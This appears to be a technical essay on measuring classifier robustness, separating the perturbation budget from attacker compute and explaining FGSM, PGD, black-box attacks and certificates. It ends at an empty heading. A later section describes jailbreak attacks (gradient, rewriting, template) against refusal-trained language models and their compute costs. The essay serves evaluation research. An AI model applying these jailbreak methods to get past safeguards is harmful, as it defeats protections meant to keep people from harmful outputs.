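# Perturbation budget and attacker work as two separate measures of classifier robustness

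## Background: how a classifier is attacked, and what cryptographers mean by work

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it by limiting how far an attacker may change each input and reporting the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon), determines which altered inputs the attacker may submit. Attacker work is the computation, queries, money or expert time spent finding an altered input that succeeds. Cryptographers have long treated the corresponding quantities separately, specifying what an attacker may do and then estimating how much work a successful attack takes.

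### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a sequence of numbers. In the widely used CIFAR-10 test set, each image is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, and the label is one of ten, such as "frog" or "truck". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function returns the right labels on a large collection of examples.

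A classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may do badly on slightly altered ones. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) demonstrated this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with GoogLeNet, a network that labels photographs. They shifted the pixel values of one photograph by ε = 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces a result of this kind of attack, in which the network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

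*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that lies within distance ε of a natural input x and that the classifier gets wrong. Some papers also require that the classifier gets x right. Neither version of the definition depends on how an attacker finds x′ or how long the search takes.

### Measuring the distance between two images

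The field commonly uses two measures of distance. The ℓ∞ distance ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker raise or lower each stored value by at most 8. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes the clipping that enforces this limit.

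The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances can rank the same changes very differently. Moving one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 0.03, and moving all 3,072 values by the same amount gives about 1.74, but the ℓ∞ distance is 8/255 in both cases. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could shift one value by half the brightness range, or shift every value by slightly more than 2/255.

An ε value therefore means little without the distance measure and the scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. They had rescaled the CIFAR-10 data to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 was not a tenth of the brightness range.

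### A gradient attack, step by step

Each value can move up to eight steps in either direction, so it has up to 17 possible settings. The ball of radius 8/255 around one CIFAR-10 image therefore holds up to 17^3072 images, or roughly 10^3780, which is too many to try. Random guessing also works badly. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random changes averaging zero have an expected effect of zero on a weighted sum of the inputs, because the increases and decreases cancel. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

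Attackers do far better with gradients. A network's loss is a number that is large when the network puts little probability on the correct label. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one number for each colour value, and the sign of that number shows whether a small increase or a small decrease in the value would raise the loss. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these numbers in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

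Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ the parameters and y the correct label. The attack moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, this changes the output by εmn. At ε = 8/255 and n = 3,072, the change is about 96m, compared with about 0.03m from altering one input of average weight. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

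For a linear model such as logistic regression, the step is exactly the most damaging change inside the ℓ∞ ball. A neural network is nonlinear, so the gradient at the original image may poorly predict how the loss changes further away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the one-step method as designed for speed, and credits Kurakin and colleagues with refining it by taking many smaller steps within the same ε, which gave better results.

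*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centres on the repeated version, called projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball of radius ε around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
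4. Project back into the ball: reset any value that has drifted more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and clip it to the range of a valid image.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of rounds or as soon as the classifier errs.

Suppose one colour value is 100 in the original image, the budget is 8 steps and α is 2. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen because the other 3,071 values are also changing. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection applies to the change as a whole. If that change is longer than ε, the attacker scales it back to length ε.

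This procedure uses the perturbation budget when it chooses a starting point inside the ball and when it projects back into the ball. The attacker's work is the number of gradient computations, which is T × R per image for T rounds from each of R starting points. Running 10,000 rounds instead of 10 at 8/255 increases the work, but the set of permissible images stays the same. Widening the ball to 16/255 adds many permissible images without increasing the computation each round takes.

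The number of rounds worth running has to be found by experiment. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss leveled off after a small number of rounds, and that restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images produced similar final losses. These results led them to conjecture that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will find points with much higher loss than PGD does, though they could not rule out isolated ones. A classifier's measured robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after such an attack, and the conjecture is one reason to take that figure seriously.

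They also compared their restriction to cryptography's polynomially bounded adversary, an attacker whose computing time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The comparison is loose, because their attacker is limited to gradient information but has no stated limit on the number of operations.

### What the attacker can see

PGD needs gradients, and computing them exactly requires the network's parameters. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

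If the answers to queries include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and recording how the scores change. Doing this one value at a time takes 3,072 extra queries for a single step on a CIFAR-10 image. Researchers have found methods that need far fewer queries, and NIST reports that recent ones typically use fewer than 1,000. An attacker who sees only the label can start from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and move along the boundary between right and wrong answers. The attacker can also train a substitute network, attack it with full access, and submit the results to the real one. In all these cases, hiding the parameters changes how much work the search takes, but the attacker still searches the same ball.

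Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume white-box access, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. The advice follows a rule that cryptographers trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, which is to assume that the attacker knows the design. A defender may still keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

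### Work factor and bits of security

A cipher's key is the standard example of such a secret. AES-128, a widely used encryption standard, has a public algorithm and a secret 128-bit key. The rules for its attackers are also public. They may study the algorithm and collect encrypted messages, and under stricter definitions they may also ask for the encryption or decryption of messages they choose, but they do not get the key. Within these rules, they can always try all 2^128 keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Cryptographers estimate that a break takes about 2^128 trials, and they can revise that estimate without changing the rules.

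NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, part of its call for encryption and signature schemes that resist quantum computers, covers which attacks are relevant and what resources they must require under separate headings. For general-purpose encryption, evaluators may assume an attacker who can obtain the decryptions of up to 2^64 chosen ciphertexts. For a scheme to qualify for the lowest of five strength categories, any attack that breaks the security definition must require computing resources at least comparable to those for a key search on AES-128.

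The older name for the effort of breaking a system is work factor. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) defines it in cryptography as the estimated computing power and time needed to break a system, and in computer security more broadly as the effort or time an intruder with specified expertise and resources can expect to need. Saltzer and Schroeder (*Proceedings of the IEEE*, 1975) illustrated it with a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who types each guess at a terminal may well give up, but a computer that tries a million a second finishes in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that this calculation is impossible for many protections, because breaking them means finding an undiscovered programming error, and how long that takes is very hard to estimate.

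When cryptographers can calculate the work an attack takes, they state it as a power of two. A scheme has n-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps, according to *What Qualifies as a "Computationally Infeasible" Attack?*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by Mike Rosulek. Because the number measures attacks, it can be much smaller than the length of the key. NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) gives a rating of 128 bits of security to both AES-128 and RSA, a public-key system, with a 3,072-bit key. RSA's rating is so far below its key length because factoring a large number is much faster than trying every key. The draft also notes growing doubt that one number is enough, given advances in code-breaking and the prospect of quantum computers.

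Powers of two are hard to picture, so Rosulek converts them into money at Amazon's October 2018 cloud-computing prices. The running times below are based on the processor he used, which runs at about 2^43 clock cycles an hour.

| Clock cycles | Approximate cost in 2018 | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 2^50 | $3.50 | 5 days |
| 2^65 | $130,000 | 480 years |
| 2^75 | $130 million | 490,000 years |
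| 2^85 | $140 billion | 500 million years |

At the same rate 2^128 cycles would cost around 10^24 dollars, and testing a key takes many cycles.

Such prices go out of date quickly, and they depend on who is buying. The first successful attack on SHA-1, a method of computing short fingerprints of files, took 2^63 evaluations in 2017. LibreTexts cites an estimate that this would cost $560,000 at Amazon's normal rates, or $110,000 for an attacker who waited for off-peak hours. For AES-128, *Update on category 1 security* (Perlner, 2020, on behalf of a NIST team) estimates that a full key search might cost about 2^64 dollars, or 1.8 × 10^19, on custom hardware like that used for mining bitcoin, based on a count of 2^143 elementary logic operations. That is tens of thousands of times less than the cloud figure, but the search would still use roughly as much energy as solar panels covering the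 whole earth could collect in 500 years.

The analogy between ciphers and classifiers is limited because the ball around an image may contain no adversarial example, in which case no amount of work will find one. With a cipher, the right key is always among the 2^128 candidates, so a complete search is certain to find it and only the amount of work is in doubt.

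## The perturbation budget: which inputs the attacker may submit

Whether the ball around an image contains an adversarial example depends on the image, its correct label, the classifier, the distance measure and the radius. Researchers quantify this in several ways, which differ in how much information they keep about each image.

### The allowed set and three measures on it

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to an input x, y for the correct label and D for the distance measure. The allowed set of x contains every input that the attacker may submit in place of x. With a perturbation budget ε, it is the ball

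A(x, ε) = { valid inputs x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε }

The word "valid" excludes impossible images, such as those with colour values below 0 or above 1. The allowed set for x includes x itself, so an image that the classifier gets wrong without any alteration counts as a failure at every budget.

Exact robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right everywhere in their allowed sets. For N test inputs,

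R(ε) = (1/N) × number of inputs xᵢ with f(x′) = yᵢ for all x′ in A(xᵢ, ε)

Carlini and colleagues give two other measures. The worst-case loss takes the largest loss anywhere in each ball and averages it over the inputs:

W(ε) = average over all xᵢ of max { L(θ, x′, yᵢ) : x′ in A(xᵢ, ε) }

A gradient attack tries to reach this maximum. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network puts on the correct label. If the loss stays below ln 2, about 0.69, throughout a ball, the correct label has more than half the probability everywhere, so the ball contains no adversarial example. A higher loss does not necessarily mean the input is misclassified, because with ten labels the correct one can still be the most probable at p = 0.2, where the loss is 1.6.

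The minimal adversarial distance needs no budget at all. It is the distance from an input to the nearest valid input that the classifier gets wrong:

d(x) = min { D(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ y }

For a linear classifier, this distance has a simple formula. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a weighted sum with weights 3, −2 and 1, and the sum for some input is 0.3. Changing each of the three values by ε can lower the sum by at most 6ε, so the sum reaches zero at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 (if the changed values stay within the allowed range). Neural networks have no such formula, and Carlini and colleagues note that evaluators usually have to approximate these measures.

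### From distances to a curve

An image survives a budget of ε exactly when its minimal adversarial distance is larger than ε. Exact robust accuracy is therefore also

R(ε) = (1/N) × number of inputs xᵢ with d(xᵢ) > ε

For example, ten test images might have minimal ℓ∞ distances of 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 20, in units of 1/255. The classifier already gets the first image wrong.

| Budget ε | Images that survive | Exact robust accuracy |
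|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 4/255 | 7 | 70% |
| 8/255 | 5 | 50% |
| 16/255 | 1 | 10% |
| 20/255 | 0 | 0% |

Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve that starts at the ordinary accuracy and never rises, because each ball contains all the smaller ones. The curve holds the same information as the distribution of distances, since its height at ε is the share of distances above ε. It drops wherever ε reaches the distance of at least one image. The area under the curve is the mean distance, here 8.2/255.

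A classifier's accuracy at a single budget leaves out most of what the full curve shows. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) describes two classifiers that both have 0% accuracy at some budget. Their mean adversarial distances are far apart, because one withstands every change up to just below that budget on every image, while the other withstands none.

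Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, out to a budget where accuracy reaches zero. This takes little extra computation with an attack that searches for the nearest adversarial example, since the evaluator only has to sort the resulting distances. With an attack built for a fixed budget, the evaluator can run a binary search on ε for each image.

### Measured accuracy and the current record

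If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.02, the minimal distance is at most 0.02, but if the attack finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the exact figure.

The best-known measured figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. It misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images when they are unaltered and another 1,997 after AutoAttack alters them. AutoAttack found no adversarial example within the budget for the other 7,371, but a different attack might. The network's exact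 robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 73.71%, and the score gives no lower limit.

*MeanSparse* (2024) reports a higher figure, 75.28% under AutoAttack, for the same network with an extra operation added, but RobustBench ranks that version second because a further attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses the AutoAttack scores and so names it the most robust. Bunzel counts 98 robust models on this board, none published after 2024, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The perturbation budget varies slightly even within this board, where RobustBench marks seven entries as using 0.031, about 7.9/255.

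### Certificates

Some methods instead prove that a ball contains no adversarial example. Such a proof is called a certificate. One kind of verifier starts with the range that each input value may take, works out the lowest and highest output each unit in the first layer could then give, and passes those ranges on through the network, layer by layer. If the final range for the correct label's score is entirely above the range for every other label's score, the proof is complete. The ranges are wider than they need to be because they let all the units reach their extremes at once, even when no single image could make them do so. The verifier can therefore fail to certify an image that has no adversarial example in its ball.

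*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of inputs for which a verifier proves robustness. Exact robust accuracy lies between certified and measured accuracy, which are sometimes close. RobustBench lists a five-layer network with a provable accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, which leaves about 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. No attacker who stays within 8/255 can reduce this network's accuracy below 32.24% on those 10,000 images, however long the search. The guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy on unaltered images, of which the network classifies only 44.73% correctly.

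A certificate for 8/255 does not establish whether an adversarial example exists at 9/255. It also guarantees little under other distance measures. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so the proof covers ℓ2 changes up to about 0.03, but the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The certificate also covers only the photograph that was verified. Carlini and colleagues consider this limit important because a defender cares about inputs that nobody has yet verified.

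A method called CLEVER gives a statistical lower estimate of the distance. It samples points near an image, measures how steeply the network's output changes there, and uses the steepest values to estimate how far from the image an attacker would have to go. Siedel and colleagues point out that the estimate is not guaranteed to be correct, and in their experiments the method performed less well than they had hoped.

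### Estimating the whole curve

Leaderboards still report one budget at a time. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, estimate the entire curve with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the nearest adversarial example rather than any example inside a fixed ball. They adapted one of these attacks from a variant of PGD, and it changes the radius as it runs. After a success it shrinks the ball towards the smallest distance that has worked so far, and after a failure it expands the ball. The distance it returns is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the estimated curve lies on or above the exact one.

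They assembled seven such attacks, added random restarts and versions aimed at particular wrong labels, and tested 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Each test used 1,000 images. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, they measured ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0, the number of values changed. The shortest distance that any attack found for each image gives what they call the attack frontier, their best estimate of the curve. Running every attack takes a lot of computation, so they used 17 of the models to choose smaller combinations of attacks, limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. They then checked the choice on the other 13 models.

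The largest combination came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 of those models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack works at a fixed budget, so its curve was drawn by running it at ten budgets and joining the points. At the one budget where evaluators normally use it under ℓ∞, AutoAttack's measured accuracy was on average 0.2 percentage points lower than the combination's, and so closer to the exact value. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, the combination's measured accuracies were 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's.

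The choice of budget affects which model looks best. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, two of the models keep 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and a third keeps 66.5%, a difference of 13 images. Scionis and colleagues also score each model on its whole curve of accuracy against budget. The score is equivalent to the model's mean distance as a percentage of an ideal mean, which uses the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves on each image. The third model comes first with 87.7, while the other two score 83.8 and 83.7. Under ℓ2, the third model ranks sixteenth of 20. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

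The frontier is only as good as the attacks in the pool. All of them use gradients with full access to the model, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks do not faithfully test a defence that hides or spoils its gradients. They also suggest rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, because more passes can only lower the new model's curve. But a stronger attack could lower the established model's curve too, so the comparison holds for this set of attacks and does not prove which model is more robust.

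Averaging over the curve still requires thinking about ε, because the average gives equal weight to every distance up to the one at which the last image fails, including distances at which an image may no longer match its label.

### What justifies a value of ε

According to Carlini and colleagues, the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that small changes do not change the true label, so a classifier that changes its answer within the ball is making a mistake. If ε is large enough to turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right, but the formula for robust accuracy counts it as wrong.

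An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey, because no colour value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The classifier has to give that grey image some label, and the label can be correct for only one class. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can have an exact robust accuracy above 10%. A milder form of the problem appears whenever two test images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so the attacker can submit it in place of either one, and the classifier's label for it must be wrong in at least one of those cases.

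How much noise it takes to invalidate an image's label depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues report that people can often still read MNIST digits under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. The customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 0.03, appears small enough to preserve the labels.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that the budget is not always small enough to keep an image recognizable. They asked three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 to label the 2,629 altered images that their network got wrong. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%.

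Three people from the same laboratory are a small sample, and a different rule for validity would give a different count. But people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the alterations clearly caused many of their errors. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, as the study assumed without testing, their average score would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues' projections for ever larger networks and training sets level off near the same figure, so a perfect score at 8/255 may be the wrong target.

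The ball also leaves out many changes that don't affect the correct label. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255. Carlini and colleagues call the distance-limited attacker "highly limited" and advise testing rotations and shifts separately for any defence presented as general. They keep the ball because it is precise and because a classifier that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

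### Malware and text

For some kinds of input, requiring the change to be small is the wrong rule. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an attacker evading a malware detector needs a program that escapes detection and keeps its malicious behaviour, but the program does not have to resemble the original. Adding a large block of unused code changes the file a lot without affecting its behaviour, while changing one byte may stop the program from running. The allowed set therefore consists of the programs that do the same harm, and no limit on the number of changed bytes describes it. Only missed malware matters as an error, since the attacker gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program.

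Text has no equivalent of a slight change in a pixel's brightness. The number of words changed is a poor guide to the change in meaning, because adding "not" to a film review can reverse its verdict and a complete rewrite can preserve it. The evaluator can still specify an allowed set, for example every version of the review in which words from a fixed list of synonyms replace some of the original words. The definition of exact robust accuracy stays the same, except that this set replaces the ball. However, the evaluator has no ε to sweep without also limiting the number of replacements.

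### A rule of the game

In each of these cases, we have to decide what the attacker may submit before we can say whether an attack has succeeded. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule strictly. If a defence claims to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger change may be useful to know about, but it does not break the defence.

Cryptographers make the same kind of decision for digital signatures, which a key holder produces with a secret key and anyone can check. In the standard definition, the attacker may ask for signatures on messages of their choice, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message they did not ask about. Without this last condition, the attacker could win by returning a signature they had received. A stricter definition also counts a new signature on a message the attacker did ask about as a forgery, which gives the attacker more ways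 to win, much as a larger ε does. Neither definition specifies how hard it is to produce a forgery.

The notation can be confusing because cryptographers often use ε for a bound on the attacker's probability of success. They call a scheme (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most t steps succeeds with probability above ε. The perturbation budget corresponds to neither this ε nor t, which limits the attacker's work.

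## Attacker work: what it costs to find a winning input

For a classifier, attacker work corresponds to t. It is the amount of a resource that an attacker uses to find an adversarial example. The evaluator chooses the perturbation budget but has to measure the work, and the measurement applies only to the attack used. If an attack finds an adversarial example after 3,000 gradient steps, then 3,000 steps are enough, but a better attack might need only 30. If it finds nothing, the evaluator doesn't learn how many steps would have been enough, because the allowed set may contain no adversarial example. A figure for work therefore means little without the allowed set, the attacker's access to the classifier and the attack's success rate.

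### Units of work

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually measure work in gradient steps, each consisting of one forward and one backward pass through the network. This count doesn't reflect the size of the network or differences in what attacks do at each step. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the work required for several attacks on language models, and one step of its gradient attack includes 128 additional forward passes to compare candidate changes.

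Queries are the natural unit for measuring a black-box attacker's work, since the classifier's owner can count them, charge for them or cut them off. But a query count omits the attacker's own computation. An attacker who trains a substitute network and attacks that instead may send very few queries and still use a lot of computation.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers neural networks use. Counting FLOPs puts gradient steps, queries and calls to other models on one scale, and the total doesn't depend on the chip. Ehghaghi and colleagues chose the unit for these reasons, but acknowledged that it ignores memory speed, delays and how much of the work can run in parallel. In PGD, for example, 1,000 steps from one starting point have to run in order, but ten restarts can run at once on ten chips, using ten times the FLOPs of a single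 run without taking longer.

Time and money are closer to what an attacker cares about. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Meyers, 2025), combines how fast a model trains with how long it survives under attack, and uses the resulting metric to reject weak designs early. The thesis then extends this metric to hardware costs. But a faster chip shortens the survival time in seconds without any change to the model. Prices also vary. The normal cost of the SHA-1 attack, for example, is five times its off-peak cost.

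Expert hours measure the work done before any search starts, such as reading a defence's code, working out why standard attacks fail on it and writing one that succeeds. The number of hours depends heavily on who does the work, and there is no fixed rate for converting it into FLOPs.

### The cost of a PGD attack

Suppose one forward pass through a network takes 10^10 FLOPs. A backward pass takes about twice as many, so a gradient step, which needs both, takes 3 × 10^10. An attack of 100 steps on one image then takes 3 × 10^12 FLOPs, or about 2^41. With 1,000 steps from each of 10 starting points, it takes 3 × 10^14, or about 2^48.

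The assumed forward pass is realistic for CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists WideResNet-28-10 as the architecture of the network ranked ninth on RobustBench. Nearly all of this architecture's computation is in convolutions, layers that compute each output from a 3 by 3 patch of positions across every channel. A typical layer near the start has 160 channels in and 160 out at 32 × 32 positions, which requires 32 × 32 × 9 × 160 × 160, or about 2.4 × 10^8, multiplications and about as many additions. Later layers have more channels at fewer positions, and the two effects cancel. The network has 21 layers that each need this many operations, two that need half as many, and a few small ones. A forward pass therefore takes about 5.2 × 10^9 multiplications and the same number of additions, or 1.05 × 10^10 FLOPs.

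Bartoldson and colleagues' top-ranked network uses the WideResNet-94-16 architecture, according to the same list. By the same count, its forward pass takes about 1.07 × 10^11 FLOPs, ten times as many. The table gives the cost of running the larger attack, with 10 restarts of 1,000 steps, on one image for each network. It assumes a chip that sustains 10^14 FLOPs per second on this task and rents for $2 an hour.

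| Unit | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-94-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| FLOPs | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Time on one chip | 3 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Rent | 0.2 cents | 2 cents |

Attacking all 10,000 test images would take about 8 hours and cost about $17 for the smaller network, and would take about 83 hours and cost about $170 for the larger one. Both attacks use the same number of steps, so reporting only the step count would hide this difference.

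A FLOP is a much smaller unit of work than a cipher trial, so 2^48 FLOPs amounts to less than 48 bits of security. NIST estimates that trying all 2^128 AES-128 keys takes 2^143 logic operations, or about 2^15 (roughly 33,000) per key. FLOPs are also cheaper than the clock cycles in Rosulek's price table, where 2^48 cycles would cost about 90 cents, several hundred times the rent above.

The two numbers also measure different things. The best known attack needs 2^128 trials to be certain of finding the key, whereas 2^48 FLOPs is only the amount of computation this attacker chose to use. The attack may have succeeded in the first ten steps, making the rest unnecessary, or it may have failed.

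### Fixed and marginal work

Fixed work is the cost of developing an attack once, and marginal work is the cost of then applying it to each further input. Suppose the fixed work is F, the attacker tries n inputs at marginal work m each, and a share s of these attempts succeed. The average work per success is

(F + nm) / (ns) = F/(ns) + m/s

The first term shrinks as the attacker tries more inputs, but the second stays the same. Failed attempts count towards both, so halving the success rate doubles the work needed for each success.

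Attackers can move work from one category to the other. PGD repeats its search for every image, so almost all of its computation is marginal. An attacker could instead search once for a single perturbation that fools the classifier on many images, and add it to each new one. In an invented example, this search takes 3 × 10^14 FLOPs and the perturbation works on 40% of images. Checking the result takes one forward pass per image. Searching separately for each image takes 3 × 10^12 FLOPs per image and works on 60% of them. The average FLOPs per success are as follows.

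| Images attacked | One shared perturbation | Separate searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 100 | 7.5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 1,000 | 7.8 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^12 |

The shared perturbation starts to take less work than separate searches at about 150 images. By 10,000 images, each success takes a fiftieth as much work, although both attackers have the same perturbation budget and face the same classifier. The shared perturbation is a poor choice for an attacker who needs one specific image misclassified, because it fails on 60% of images.

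An attacker can also search on a smaller substitute model and transfer the results to the real target. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter language model. The transferred attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, and running more steps on the substitute did not raise that rate. According to the paper's results, the substitute had half a billion parameters, so each pass through it takes one-sixteenth of the computation. If direct searches on the target always succeeded, the attacker would save a factor of 16 × 0.15 = 2.4 per success, and more if direct searches sometimes failed. However, the paper's set-up description gives a different substitute, with 8 billion parameters. Using that one would save no computation on the search, and its only benefit would be access to gradients.

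### Equal success at different cost

*Risk Under Pressure* applies a work factor to language models meant to refuse harmful requests. An attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer. There is no perturbation budget because, depending on the attack, the attacker may rewrite the request freely or add text to it.

Ehghaghi and colleagues count FLOPs using a standard approximation. For a model with N parameters and a text of L tokens (words or pieces of words), a forward pass takes about 2NL FLOPs and a backward pass about twice that. They add up the passes through the target, any second model that helps the attacker, and a judge, which is another language model that decides whether the answer is harmful. They plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average FLOPs used per request. Their main summary figure is the average used by the time the attack has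 succeeded on half of the requests, which they set to infinity if it never does.

Three attacks ran for up to ten steps each on the base version of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters. One used gradients, one had a second language model rewrite the request, and one used fixed templates. All three eventually succeeded on every request, so their final success rates were identical. Reaching 50% success took 59.3 TFLOPs for the gradient attack, 11.2 for the rewriting attack and 9.2 for the template attack, where one TFLOP is 10^12 floating-point operations.

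For a version of the model further trained on preference data, the same figures rose to 521.2, 79.9 and 40.9 TFLOPs. The gradient attack again required the most compute, and it had the lowest success rate, at 52% compared with 75% for rewriting and 67% for templates.

These totals partly reflect the size of the target. The figure for the gradient attack rose from 20.0 TFLOPs on the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models to 399.7 on the largest, a factor of 20. But the largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute, even if it is no harder to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) observed this effect directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Their attacks needed similar numbers of steps against Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, yet larger models always took more FLOPs to attack. An attacker who runs the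 target on their own hardware has to do this extra computation. If the attacker only sends queries, the target's owner does it, and the attacker pays whatever the owner charges.

The reported totals also appear too low for the paper's formulas. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, processes about 2,000 tokens per call. One call should take 2 × 8 × 10^9 × 2,000 FLOPs, or 32 TFLOPs, which is more than the entire reported total for reaching 50% success with two of the three attacks. Even half as many tokens would take 16 TFLOPs. The formula for the gradient attack gives about 210 TFLOPs for the search in a single step, but the reported total is 59.3 TFLOPs.

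The order of the three attacks is still plausible, because the gradient attack's steps require by far the most computation. It also took the longest, at 3 to 10 hours on one GPU for a run of 200 requests, compared with half an hour to an hour for each of the others. The exact ratios are much less certain.

Whether the judge counts toward the total depends on the attacker, because one who reads the answers personally uses time instead of FLOPs. The issue hardly arises with an image classifier, since the attacker can see at once whether the label has changed.

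### Attack and defence compute

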